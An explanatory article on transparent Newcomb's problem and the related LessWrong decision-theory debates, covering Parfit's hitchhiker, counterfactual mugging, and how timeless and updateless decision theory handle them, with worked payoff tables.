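# Transparent Newcomb's problem in the LessWrong decision theory debates

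## Transparent Newcomb's problem and the two cases discussed with it

Transparent Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. A predictor who is very good at forecasting people's choices sets two boxes in front of you. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise. You can see into both boxes before you choose. Taking both seems better because you get an extra $1,000, but people who would take both hardly ever find the million.

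Gary Drescher described a version of the problem in the book *Good and Real* (2006). From 2009, Drescher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai and others debated it on LessWrong, a rationality forum that Yudkowsky founded. They discussed it alongside two other problems, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, in which you also choose after learning a fact that seems to make a sacrifice pointless.

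### Newcomb's problem, closed and open

The original problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has one closed box. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that you would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. You can take box B alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). On LessWrong, the predictor is usually called Omega, and writers stipulate that Omega is honest about the rules.

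The two standard theories of rational choice disagree about this case. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Your choice can't change what is in box B, so taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking box B alone, however likely box B is to be full. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, given all you have observed. If you learned that you had one-boxed, you would be 99% confident that box B was full, so your expected payoff would be $990,000. If you learned that you had two-boxed, it would be 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. In Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the one-boxer asks, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" The two-boxer answers that Omega chooses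 to reward irrational dispositions, and that it is too late to do anything about it.

In the transparent version, box B is transparent as well. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Drescher with the idea, but it may be older than his book. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace a variant with two transparent boxes to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. If you see the million in box B, the only change for CDT is that p is now 1. You can have $1,000,000 by taking only box B, or $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

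EDT recommends one-boxing in the standard Newcomb's problem but two-boxing in the transparent version. The formulas that MacDermott and colleagues use show why. Write U for your payoff, D for your act and Obs for what you have observed. An evidential agent ranks each act d by E[U | D = d, Obs], the average payoff given that act and your observations. A causal agent ranks it by E[U | do(D = d), Obs], where "do" means that something sets the act from outside, so the act carries no information about what would normally have produced it. With box B closed, the two quantities differ because D = d is evidence about the prediction. With box B open, Obs already includes its contents, so your act provides no further evidence about them. If box B is full, both formulas give $1,001,000 for two-boxing and $1,000,000 for one-boxing. If it is empty, they give $1,000 and $0. Both theories therefore recommend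 taking both boxes, whether box B is full or empty.

Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, makes Omega good but fallible, with a couple of dozen correct predictions behind it rather than a thousand. An evidential agent who imagines taking both boxes in front of a full box then concludes that Omega has made its first mistake, which is more likely than the agent hallucinating the million. If Omega were never wrong, imagining taking both boxes might instead make the agent doubt its eyes, which could restore the old evidential argument for taking one box. The agent would then have to reason from a visible impossibility, which is a separate problem.

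The predictor can also follow this reasoning, so CDT and EDT agents will nearly always find box B empty and leave with $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues put the agents' average winnings at $11,000. They note that either kind of agent would commit beforehand to one-boxing on seeing a full box if it could, since this would raise the average to $990,010. Arbital concludes that EDT cannot be the theory for people who care about the "why ain'cha rich?" question. EDT agents do well in the closed-box problem, but they do as badly as CDT agents in the open one.

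### Two rules for filling the box

The filling rule as described so far is vague, as it was in much of the LessWrong debate. "Omega fills the box if it predicts that you will one-box" leaves out what Omega assumes you will see in the box when you choose. There are two ways to make the rule precise, and Drescher's book contains both.

Under rule A, the predictor simulates you seeing a full box, and fills the real box only if the simulated you takes one box. Drescher said on LessWrong that the transparent-boxes problem in *Good and Real* uses this rule. Yudkowsky and Soares, Arbital, and MacDermott and colleagues also use it.

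Under rule B, the predictor runs two simulations, one with a full box and one with an empty box, and fills the real box only if you would one-box in both simulations. Section 6.3 of the book presents this dual-simulation version. Yudkowsky described the same version, with a 1% error rate for Omega, in a correction to the July 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory*.

Comparing the rules requires looking at policies, which specify an act for each thing you might see. There are four policies, because you might see a full box or an empty one, and in each case you can one-box or two-box. Dawn Drescher's post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* names them. ("Drescher" alone refers here to Gary Drescher, a different writer.) The one-boxer always one-boxes, and the two-boxer always two-boxes. The conformist one-boxes only if the box is full, and the rebel one-boxes only if it is empty.

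Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time, whether the box should be full or empty. Each policy's average payoff is then 99% of what it earns when the box is as the rule requires, plus 1% of what it earns when the predictor errs.

| Policy | Earns if box is full | Earns if box is empty | Average, rule A | Average, rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
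| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Rebel | $1,001,000 | $0 | $10,010 | $10,010 |
| Two-boxer | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Only the conformist's average depends on the rule. Under rule A the conformist passes the single test, so the box should be full, and the average is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Under rule B the conformist fails the test with the empty box, so the box should be empty, and the average is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. That is $10 worse than plain two-boxing, because when Omega fills the box by mistake, the conformist leaves behind the $1,000 in the other box.

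Under both rules, the best policy is to take one box when box B is full, but the rules differ on what to do when it is empty. Under rule A you should take the $1,000, because the predictor doesn't consider what you would do with an empty box, and a policy of taking the money gains you $10 on average. Under rule B the same policy costs you $979,010 on average, so if policies are the right thing to evaluate, you should leave the $1,000 and walk away with nothing. Drescher accepts this, and has said that section 6.3 argues for giving up the $1,000 even when box B is empty. This recommendation is much harder to accept than one-boxing when you can see the million dollars, and someone who says only "I one-box on the transparent version" has not said whether they accept it.

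The exact error rate makes little difference to the ranking, since under rule B the one-boxer comes out ahead as long as Omega errs less than 49.95% of the time. But the rate must be above zero for a one-boxer to face an empty box in reality. If Omega were perfect, a one-boxer could see an empty box only inside a simulation.

### Is the problem coherent?

In February 2010 Drescher published the post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, which used a transparent-boxes case with an unknown digit of pi to attack Yudkowsky's theory. One of the first commenters thought the transparent problem itself was at fault. A rebel could two-box on seeing a full box and one-box on seeing an empty one. Omega fills the box if it predicts one-boxing and leaves it empty if it predicts two-boxing, so the rebel always does the opposite of what Omega predicted. Omega therefore cannot satisfy the terms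 of the problem.

Drescher replied by restating rule A. The predictor tentatively supposes that the million is in the box, simulates what you do, and fills the box if you one-box in the simulation. The rebel two-boxes in the simulation, so the rebel gets an empty box, one-boxes, and leaves with nothing. This breaks no term of the problem, because the rules never required the predictor to leave the box empty based on what you would do when you see it empty. Drescher also edited the post, adding that the simulator predicts whether the agent one-boxes "if I see $1M".

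This objection seems right against the loose rule, on which Omega forecasts your actual choice without supposing anything about what you see. Arbital makes the same point, that no such rule can work for every possible agent. The loose rule also has a milder fault, which is that it doesn't settle whether the conformist gets a full box or an empty one. The conformist one-boxes on seeing a full box and two-boxes on seeing an empty one, so either prediction would come true. Rules A and B both settle the matter, since the box is full under rule A and empty under rule B.

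MacDermott and colleagues later turned the repair into a general principle. They argue that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, meaning its whole way of responding to what it might see, and never on the single decision it ends up making. Otherwise the dependence is circular, because the decision also depends on the prediction. They add that the difficulty arises even without any claim about causes, since the statistical claim that 99% of one-boxers find a full box and 99% of two-boxers an empty one is false of a population of rebels. They also mention a different solution, which they find in the work of the philosopher Christopher Meacham, of forbidding agents from following such policies. Drescher's reply has the advantage of not requiring this restriction.

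A drawback of the repair is that "99% accurate" no longer means quite what it did with a closed box. Under rule A, an empty box amounts to a claim about what you would have done in front of a full one, which nobody can check. The Arbital entry therefore counts Omega's successes only among players who saw a full box. Some players who saw an empty box were indignant about it, but the entry suggests that, given Omega's accuracy in the testable cases, they were probably wrong about what they would have done.

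In the 2010 thread, Yudkowsky gave a more general answer than Drescher's. He wrote that the paradox of the rebel comes from a false belief about Omega, not from a flaw in the decision theory. But whenever an agent can observe an effect of its decision before making it, the problem has to include a consistent account of how Omega simulates the versions of the agent that see different things.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

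In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. In the version in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, you and the driver are both perfectly selfish, and the driver is extremely good at reading faces. The driver will take you to town if you will pay $100 from a cash machine when you get there. You would like to say yes, but you know that once you are in town you will have no further reason to pay. The driver sees that you know this and leaves you to die.

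Yudkowsky and Soares choose figures that highlight the similarity to the boxes. The fare is $1,000, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and death is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Arriving in town corresponds to seeing the full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. Once in town, a causal agent refuses to pay because it would gain nothing by paying. An evidential agent also refuses, because it has already observed its rescue and paying would only bring the bad news that it is $1,000 poorer. The driver can usually tell that neither agent will pay, so both tend to die in the desert.

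The hitchhiker case matches rule A, because the driver asks only what you would do after a rescue. A hitchhiker left in the sand has no choice like the one in front of an empty box. Within that limit the two cases are closely alike, and according to Arbital no known decision theory distinguishes them. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would pay the driver and still take both boxes. They suspect this is due to framing, since one story makes a heap of money vivid and the other makes death vivid, and failing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so easily changed deserve little trust. That is fair, but it leaves open which intuition to reject. A convinced two-boxer can accept the likeness and conclude that a rational hitchhiker, once safe, keeps the money.

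### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging* removes the benefit altogether. Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You know that Omega is honest and can predict what you would do, and you must decide whether to pay.

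Before the toss, a person who would pay can expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a person who would refuse can expect nothing. Once the coin has landed and the $10,000 is gone, the choice affects only whether they lose $100. Someone who applies CDT or EDT to what they now know will therefore refuse.

Nesov rules out the obvious ways you could benefit from paying. You hear of the game only after the toss, so you could not have signed a contract beforehand that would penalise you for refusing. You will never meet Omega again, so you gain nothing from a reputation for paying. Even if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, the coin falls the same way in nearly all branches, so you cannot count on another version of you collecting the $10,000 in a different one.

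When you face a full box, or reach town with the driver, you have already received the large benefit before anyone asks you for the small sacrifice. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, you know that you will never receive it. Drescher pointed out on LessWrong that the closest box case is the empty box under rule B, where you also give up a small sum for the sake of a large reward that you would have had if a chance event had gone the other way. In the box case, that event is Omega's error instead of a coin toss. Drescher preferred Nesov's version because it needs one simulation while the dual-simulation problem needs two, and because Omega tells you how the coin fell, while the person facing the boxes has to work out that an error has occurred.

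Yudkowsky at first credited the coin story to Drescher, then corrected this. He retold it in *Timeless Decision Theory*, with $1,000 at stake against $1,000,000, and endorsed paying. He argued that an agent expecting many such problems would rewrite itself to pay, so a theory that advises refusing is one its followers would want to replace. Nesov and Dai proposed deciding by the probabilities you held before the toss. Yudkowsky already had a theory that covered the closed-box problem and the hitchhiker, but he admitted that he had no general theory that would recommend paying Omega.

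## Timeless decision theory: why it takes one box, and where it fails

For part of 2009, Yudkowsky kept referring to a theory he had not written up, and LessWrong readers tried to guess its contents. In August, Dai asked why he hadn't mentioned earlier that timeless decision theory (TDT) was mainly about logical uncertainty, which would have saved people a lot of time. Yudkowsky answered with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting ideas from which a well-prepared reader could rebuild the theory. The one-sentence version is that you should choose as though you control the output of the abstract computation you carry out, including wherever else someone runs or simulates it.

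### Two calculators

Logical uncertainty means not knowing the result of a fully specified calculation. You have all the facts you need to multiply 123 by 456, for example, but you don't know the answer until you work it out. Yudkowsky argued that causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, need to represent this uncertainty separately. He took the mathematics of these graphs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

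Two calculators from the same factory on Earth, one now on Mars and the other on Venus, are about to multiply 123 by 456. You inspected every part of both before they left. If you hear that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will expect 56,088 on Venus too. Pearl's rules seem to forbid this, because once you know everything about the common causes of two events, and have observed nothing that both events affect, learning about one should not change what you expect of the other. Copies of a letter sent to both planets follow this rule, since opening the Mars envelope tells you what is in the Venus envelope only if you hadn't already read the letter. The calculators seem to break it, since you have examined their common cause completely and still expect the displays to match. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph is missing a node for the unknown result of 123 × 456, with arrows to both displays.

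Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of this in a 2010 paper, also titled *Timeless Decision Theory*. Two calculators are about to multiply 678 by 987, and you know only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. For each display, you give each answer a 50% chance. Without the extra node, the graph would treat the displays as independent, with a 25% chance that the first shows 669,186 while the second shows 669,168. But you wouldn't pay even 10 cents for a bet that wins $100 on that combination. The paper adds that the node describes our uncertainty, which behaves as if the answer were a cause. Yudkowsky was not claiming that a number located somewhere in space acts on the displays.

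### From the calculators to the boxes

A predictor who simulates you runs the same computation you do. In the 2010 paper, Andy's mind runs on a computer. The experimenters copy him just after 7 a.m., let the copy choose between the boxes, and fill or empty the closed box B accordingly. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. Both choices are outputs of the same computation, so an observer who wants to forecast them should connect both to one node. A CDT agent would forecast other players' choices from their common cause, but it treats its own choice as unconnected to anything earlier. It therefore imagines a world in which one computation gives two different answers. Yudkowsky objected that the agent can see that this world is impossible.

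Pearl's method for working out what would have happened is a kind of surgery on the graph. You cut the arrows leading into a node, set the node to the value you want to consider, recompute everything downstream of it, and leave the rest alone. CDT in effect performs this surgery on your physical act. TDT performs it on the node for the output of your decision computation. In Yudkowsky's formula, you choose the act A that maximises

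Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the value of an outcome, and X □→ O means that O would happen if X were the case. The cut could also go elsewhere. *Decision theory*, a LessWrong post from September 2009, describes agents who set a node for their own "innards". They one-box on the closed problem as well, because the same innards would have led Omega to fill the box.

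The cut prevents bad inferences. Suppose an agent has one act worth 6 and another worth 7, and knows that it always picks the best act available. If it supposes that it picks the act worth 6, it can infer that this act is worth at least 7, which is false. Cutting the output off from its causes blocks the inference. It also separates TDT from EDT in the smoking lesion problem, in which a gene causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. EDT recommends against smoking because smoking is evidence of having the gene. Under TDT, the gene is a cause of the choice, so the choice can't change it, and you may as well smoke.

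This analysis covers the case where you see a full box, using rule A (Omega tests only what you do with a full box) and ignoring Omega's small error rate.

1. You see $1,000,000 in box B. The node to alter is the answer your computation gives when it sees a full box. Arrows run from this node to your act and to Omega's simulation of you, and from the simulation to the contents of box B.
2. Set the node to "one box". The simulation takes one box, Omega fills box B, and you leave with $1,000,000.
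3. Set the node to "both". The simulation takes both boxes, Omega leaves box B empty, and you leave with at most $1,000.
4. The first outcome is far better, so you take one box.

An evidential agent would reject step 3 because it can see that the box is full. Yudkowsky gave the rule that permits this step in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, which he posted the day after the summary. Even if you already know some of the consequences of your output, you recompute what they would have been with a different output. The hitchhiker who has reached town therefore pays, reasoning that refusing would have meant being left in the desert. The hitchhiker doesn't need to have made a promise, or even to have known about the prediction at the time, as long as the driver can show that it was a real prediction and not a lucky guess. Arbital applies the same reasoning to the full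 box, but adds that TDT without the updateless feature happens to get the best score here and does not do so on such problems in general.

A TDT agent believes that the box it sees is full, but rejects two-boxing because the box would have been empty if its computation had returned two-boxing. The calculator argument has to establish more here than in the closed-box problem, where you haven't seen either display. When the box is open, you have in effect seen one display, since you can infer from the full box what your computation returns if Omega is reliable. The calculators show that you should expect the two results to match, but they don't show, without a further argument, that you should judge an act by supposing a result you can already see is false.

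Drescher had raised a similar worry about Newcomb's problem in general. He wondered whether Yudkowsky was assuming his conclusion by stipulating that a change to one instance of a computation changes all the others. Yudkowsky replied that, under the rules of causal graphs, anyone who has inspected both calculators and still expects them to agree must include the shared node. That is a good reply for the closed box, but it doesn't explain why someone who has looked inside should keep using the node in this way.

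### Choosing which facts to hold fixed

Drescher thought the dispute came down to which facts you hold fixed when you imagine acting differently. In August 2009 he proposed meta-circular decision theory, in which the agent chooses which facts to hold fixed as well as which act to take. It considers different sets of facts to leave out of its reasoning and picks the set that leads to the best outcome when it then chooses an act. It repeats the process until the choice of facts no longer changes the act.

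Yudkowsky objected that the agent needs a decision theory to judge which set of facts leads to the best outcome, so the result may depend on the theory it starts with. Suppose a CDT agent starts this process at 7 a.m. It sees that adopting TDT will lead to more favorable predictions by anyone who examines its source code later that day. But it can't cause anything that happened before 7 a.m., so it keeps CDT for predictions based on its earlier code. This mixture is stable, and the agent would still take both boxes if Omega had filled a transparent box at 6 a.m. Yudkowsky therefore regarded the proposal as a test of whether an agent using a given theory, such as TDT, would choose to keep it, but not yet as a decision theory.

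Drescher replied that his proposal had been hasty and "too simpleminded to be correct", and called TDT more promising than any other decision theory he knew of. He still saw a use for a test that compares theories. People may not naturally reason as TDT prescribes, so someone would have to persuade them to start, even after the predictor has examined them.

### What Yudkowsky could not solve

TDT's answer to Drescher's question is that whatever depends on your output may change, while everything else stays as you know it to be. Because of this rule, TDT could not give the answer Yudkowsky wanted in counterfactual mugging, a gap he had admitted in the July 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory*.

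Your output affects Omega's prediction but not the coin, so a coin that came up tails stays at tails when you perform the surgery. You lose the $100 that Omega asks for if you set your output to "pay", and nothing if you set it to "refuse". Omega's prediction changes between the two cases, but it only matters if the coin came up heads, and you have ruled that out by updating. TDT therefore refuses to pay. TDT can recompute a full box or a rescue because each is a consequence of your output, but it can't recompute the coin flip. Yudkowsky wrote that he seemed to want to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, but had no good formal way to say which earlier state of knowledge to use.

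Rule B, under which Omega fills the box only if you would one-box whether it looks full or empty, causes a similar problem. If you would one-box in both cases but find the box empty, you can infer that Omega has made one of its rare errors. If you hold that error fixed, like the coin, you gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind, so you take it. But Omega can foresee this when it simulates you with an empty box, so agents who reason this way find box B empty 99% of the time.

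You could instead recompute the contents of the box from scratch, as with the full box. Leaving the $1,000 then looks excellent, because box B would almost certainly have been full. Which calculation TDT prescribes depends on how you draw the graph, and Yudkowsky said his August summary skipped the instructions for drawing it. In July he had said that TDT worked only when the other party's decision depended solely on your choice in the case at hand. But under rule B, Omega's decision depends on both what you would do with a full box and what you would do with an empty one.

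The July post also described two problems that don't involve boxes. In one, from the economist Robin Hanson, ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six can then offer half the pie to the four outsiders and keep a quarter each, which leaves all six members of the new majority better off. Another majority can then break that deal, and so on without end. A commenter pointed out that cooperative game theorists already knew this problem as an "empty core", and that nobody seemed to have a really good solution.

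The other problem came from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two TDT agents who know that they reason alike will cooperate. In less symmetrical games, however, each agent may want its choice to depend on how the other's choice depends on its own. Yudkowsky didn't know how to stop the resulting regress.

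### The digit of pi

In the coin case, TDT holds fixed a fact that Yudkowsky wanted to set aside. Drescher's February 2010 post, *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, showed that the theory could also let you change a fact that plainly ought to stay fixed.

Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it meant for one computation to "depend on" another. Yudkowsky replied that D depends on C if, given what you currently know, different outputs of C would let you infer new facts about D's output. Ideally, you could infer D's exact output from each possible output of C. When you use TDT to consider a different decision, you also suppose a change in everything that depends on your decision in this sense.

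In Drescher's counterexample, the predictor has an infallible simulator, D, which predicts whether you will one-box if you see $1,000,000. It also has a module, E, which computes whether a certain digit of pi is zero. The predictor picks the digit's position at random, far enough along that you can't compute the digit, and tells you the position. You can therefore only assign a 0.1 probability to the digit being zero. Box B gets the million if either D predicts that you will one-box or E finds that the digit is zero, but not both. Otherwise, it stays empty. The table assumes that you take the $1,000 whenever box B is empty.

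| Your act if you see $1,000,000 | Digit | Probability | Box B | You leave with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Not zero | 0.9 | Full | $1,000,000 |
| One-box | Zero | 0.1 | Empty | $1,000 |
| Two-box | Not zero | 0.9 | Empty | $1,000 |
| Two-box | Zero | 0.1 | Full | $1,001,000 |

One-boxing on a full box is worth $900,100 on average, and two-boxing $101,000. Once you see the million, you know that exactly one of the two conditions holds. If you one-box, D predicted it, so the digit is not zero, and if you two-box, D predicted that, so the digit is zero. You can infer E's output from each possible output of your decision computation, so E depends on your decision by Yudkowsky's definition. TDT therefore treats the digit as something you can change, and under TDT you should two-box if you care enough about the digit being zero. Drescher objected that in reality you have no choice about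 a digit of pi.

The fault seems broader than Drescher's example shows. If D and E change together, the box is full whichever act you consider, so the extra $1,000 makes two-boxing look better even to someone who doesn't care about pi. One commenter objected that the inference runs backwards along a causal arrow, from the money to the digit, which TDT shouldn't allow. Drescher replied that the link was logical rather than causal, and that TDT, as Yudkowsky had specified it, followed such links.

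Other commenters doubted that two-boxing was a mistake. Drescher asked them to imagine many trials, each with a different person and a different digit, where everyone badly wants their own digit to be zero. About a tenth of the people in each group, one-boxers and two-boxers, get a zero, but about nine tenths of the one-boxers find the million, compared with a tenth of the two-boxers. A commenter replied that all the two-boxers who *see* the million have a zero, and asked why someone who sees it shouldn't choose to be one of them. Drescher answered that two-boxing would be wrong if it would probably have meant an empty box, and that the original transparent problem raises the same question.

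The equal tenths are a convincing argument that nobody controls the digit, and a committed two-boxer can accept that. The case for leaving the $1,000 behind is weaker because it relies on counting the people who never saw a full box, and whether to count them is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

### Two proposed repairs

Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two ways to repair it. One was to build a graph of which mathematical facts make others true. Changing D would then also change whether exactly one of D and E holds, but would leave E the same. The other was to treat what you learn by mathematical reasoning differently from what you learn by observation. You know how D and E are related only because you looked in a box, so the full box should be a physical node with arrows from both D and E. Changing your decision then changes D and the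 box, but not E.

Yudkowsky preferred the repair based on observation. He admitted that it looked a bit ad hoc, but found that it also solved another problem. Suppose Omega tells you that you and Agent X make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, and Agent X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. If you treat the match as a logical fact, it seems that you can make the paper cooperate by cooperating yourself. If you treat it as something Omega found by checking two separate results, your choice has no effect on the paper, so you should defect. Without some such rule, he wrote, your decision ends up "correlated" with the price of fish and whether it's raining.

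Drescher doubted that either repair would work without assuming what it was supposed to explain. He asked what the arrows in a graph of mathematics would mean if they didn't just stand for logical inference, and whether mathematical causation was even a coherent idea. He also doubted the other repair's distinction between observation and reasoning. If you read on a screen that a theorem-proving program has proved a conjecture, you have learned a mathematical fact by observation. Likewise, the predictor could calculate from the laws of physics that the box will contain $1,000,000, and tell you so while your eyes are shut.

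He also pressed Yudkowsky on the word "depends". Under the new rule, you draw arrows to physical facts that depend on your decision. But you need to know what depends on your decision before you can draw the arrows, and the rule was meant to settle that. Yudkowsky tried keeping mathematical uncertainty in one part of the graph, where inferences run in both directions, and building physical uncertainty, where influence runs only one way, on top of it. He still needed a special rule for mathematical facts that you learn by observing the effects of your own decision, and could only hope that it was a special case of something more elegant.

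Another commenter proposed a simpler ban on inferring one mathematical fact from another by way of a physical one. A reply in the same thread described a game in which this ban would reduce your winnings. A hidden calculation produces a number E, which is 0, 1 or 2, and you choose a number C from the same three. Your prize is 10 raised to the power (E + C) mod 3, so it is 1, 10 or 100. A perfect predictor has forecast your choice as D, and a display shows (E − D) mod 3. Suppose it shows 0, which means E equals D. If you choose 1, then D and E are both 1, and you win 100. Choosing one more than the displayed number, counting round from 2 to 0, always wins 100. Under the ban, you couldn't use the display to infer anything about E, so you could only guess, and would win 37 on average. A good repair would have to block the inference about pi but still allow the inference about E.

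Drescher had also asked why TDT needed its causal graph at all. If you could work out the consequences of changing a mathematical fact, you could skip the graph and ask directly whether one-boxing leads to the million. Dai replied that his own theory basically took this approach. His theory also avoids the error about pi.

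## Updateless decision theory: choosing a policy before looking

Dai's theory, which came to be known as updateless decision theory (UDT), began with Nesov's answer to counterfactual mugging. In that problem, Omega tosses a coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on tails. Nesov proposed judging the choice by the probabilities you held before the toss, which favor paying. You use the result of the toss only to find out which part of your plan to carry out.

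Dai credited Nesov with both the problem and the no-update solution, and wrote that his own contribution was to understand Nesov and restate the solution more clearly. He also urged Nesov to write longer posts, since readers often needed to have nearly the same idea already to follow his comments.

Drescher had independently reached a similar position when he argued for leaving the $1,000 behind even when the box is empty under rule B, where Omega tests your response to both a full and an empty box. He told the forum that this case and Nesov's rest on the same principle of continuing to use the original probabilities of a chance event after you learn its outcome. He would do this in everyday decisions too. He added that the sacrifice is easier to justify if the coin is quantum and the many-worlds interpretation is true, because the original probabilities then describe branches that all exist.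 But he called his argument ad hoc and was pleased that people on LessWrong were working on a more formal one.

### How the algorithm works

Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009, when Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all the AI's memories and sensory data and has to return an output. If S returns Y on this input rather than Z, every program that calls S with X will get Y, and so will any program that calls a different piece of code that always gives the same output as S. Dai treated the physical universe as one more program with S somewhere inside it.

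The algorithm works as follows.

1. S starts with a list of world programs, which are decision problems written as computer programs that call S. It also has a utility function, which gives a value to each way the programs might run.
2. When S receives X, it considers each output Y that it could return. For each one, it estimates how likely the programs are to run in each possible way if S returns Y on X.
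3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the quantity that S maximises as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible history E of all the programs together, and U(E) is the value of that history. M is what Dai called the mathematical intuition. It gives the probability of E if the algorithm were to return Y on receiving X.

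Ordinary updating would remove the histories in which S never receives X and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Dai's algorithm keeps all the histories at their original probabilities. Those that don't depend on what S returns for X add the same amount to every option, so only the histories that do depend on it affect the choice.

Counterfactual mugging shows why this matters. In Dai's world program, the AI starts with $100. (Dai swapped heads and tails, but the sides here are Nesov's.) If S returns "pay" on tails, the AI ends with $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", it ends with $100 either way. S therefore pays, even though its input shows that the coin came up tails. Omega doesn't have to be very reliable. At these stakes, paying is better if it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

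Dai used the example of an urn to show that an algorithm that never updates can still learn from experience. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. The AI predicts the color of each ball before it is drawn, and scores more points the higher the probability it gave to the actual color. Its best first prediction is a 50% chance of red. After one red ball is drawn, its best prediction is a 4/9 chance of red, the same as with ordinary updating. A prediction made after that first red ball affects the score only in the orderings that begin with red, so the AI does best by matching the proportions in those orderings. The two methods differ when an answer given in one situation affects what happens in another.

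AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, reduced the theory to the instruction to choose the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility. Suppose that in Parfit's hitchhiker, death in the desert is worth 0, a free rescue 10 and a rescue you pay for 9. If you condition on already being in town, refusing to pay is worth 10 and paying is worth 9. If you don't, a strategy of paying is still worth 9, but a strategy of refusing is worth 0, because the driver can tell that you would refuse and leaves you in the desert.

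### Is timeless decision theory updateless?

When Yudkowsky summarised TDT later in August 2009, Nesov objected that it was a different kind of theory from an updateless one. He said an updateless theory chooses a whole strategy, a function from states of knowledge to actions, while TDT chooses an action separately in each state of knowledge. Nesov didn't want to become a TDT agent, because such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself into something more updateless, just as a CDT agent has reason to rewrite itself into something like TDT. In other words, TDT lacked reflective consistency, meaning that its followers would choose to replace it.

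Nesov himself called the updateless idea "rather vacuous". It was reflectively consistent more or less by definition, and it didn't explain how to find the best strategy. Yudkowsky preferred Dai's version, which he called a genuine, reflectively consistent updateless theory that makes the correct decision on the spot, without needing to fix a strategy for all time from some privileged vantage point. He first named it after Dai alone, but settled on "Nesov-Dai" because both men seemed to think that Nesov's idea was the important one. Nesov replied that he too had meant the decisions to be made locally, and that each must then fit with all the others, including any that turn out to be mistakes.

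Reflective consistency is only a weak recommendation for a decision theory, because two theories can both be reflectively consistent and still disagree about whether to pay in counterfactual mugging. In the comments on his post, Dai considered an AI that returns whatever its creator would have put in a giant table of answers to every possible input. If the creator followed CDT, he conjectured, the AI would be reflectively consistent and would one-box on Newcomb's problem, but it would still defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging if Omega had made its prediction before the creator began writing the code.

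### The digit of pi as a program

In the thread under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Dai applied his method to Drescher's counterexample, in which box B is full if either Omega predicts that you would one-box on seeing the million or a distant digit of pi is zero, but not both. Dai represented your wish for the digit to be zero by adding $1 billion to the payout. His program runs in four steps:

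1. Check whether the digit is zero.
2. Predict what S returns when its input says that box B is full.
3. If exactly one of the two conditions holds, call S with the input "full". Otherwise, call it with the input "empty".
4. Pay S what it takes from the boxes, plus $1 billion if the digit is zero.

When the box is empty, S should obviously take the $1,000. That leaves the answer to a full box.

| Answer to a full box | Payout if digit is zero (probability 0.1) | Payout if not (probability 0.9) | Average |
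|---|---|---|---|
| Two-box | $1,001,001,000 | $1,000 | $100,101,000 |
| One-box | $1,000,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,900,100 |

One-boxing is better by $799,100. The billion doesn't affect this gap, because it adds $100 million to both averages. An agent that first updated on seeing the million would instead compare $1,001,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. Dai's agent avoids this because it doesn't use its input when it works out what depends on its answer. At that stage it doesn't take into account that exactly one of the conditions holds, so its answer gives it no information about the digit.

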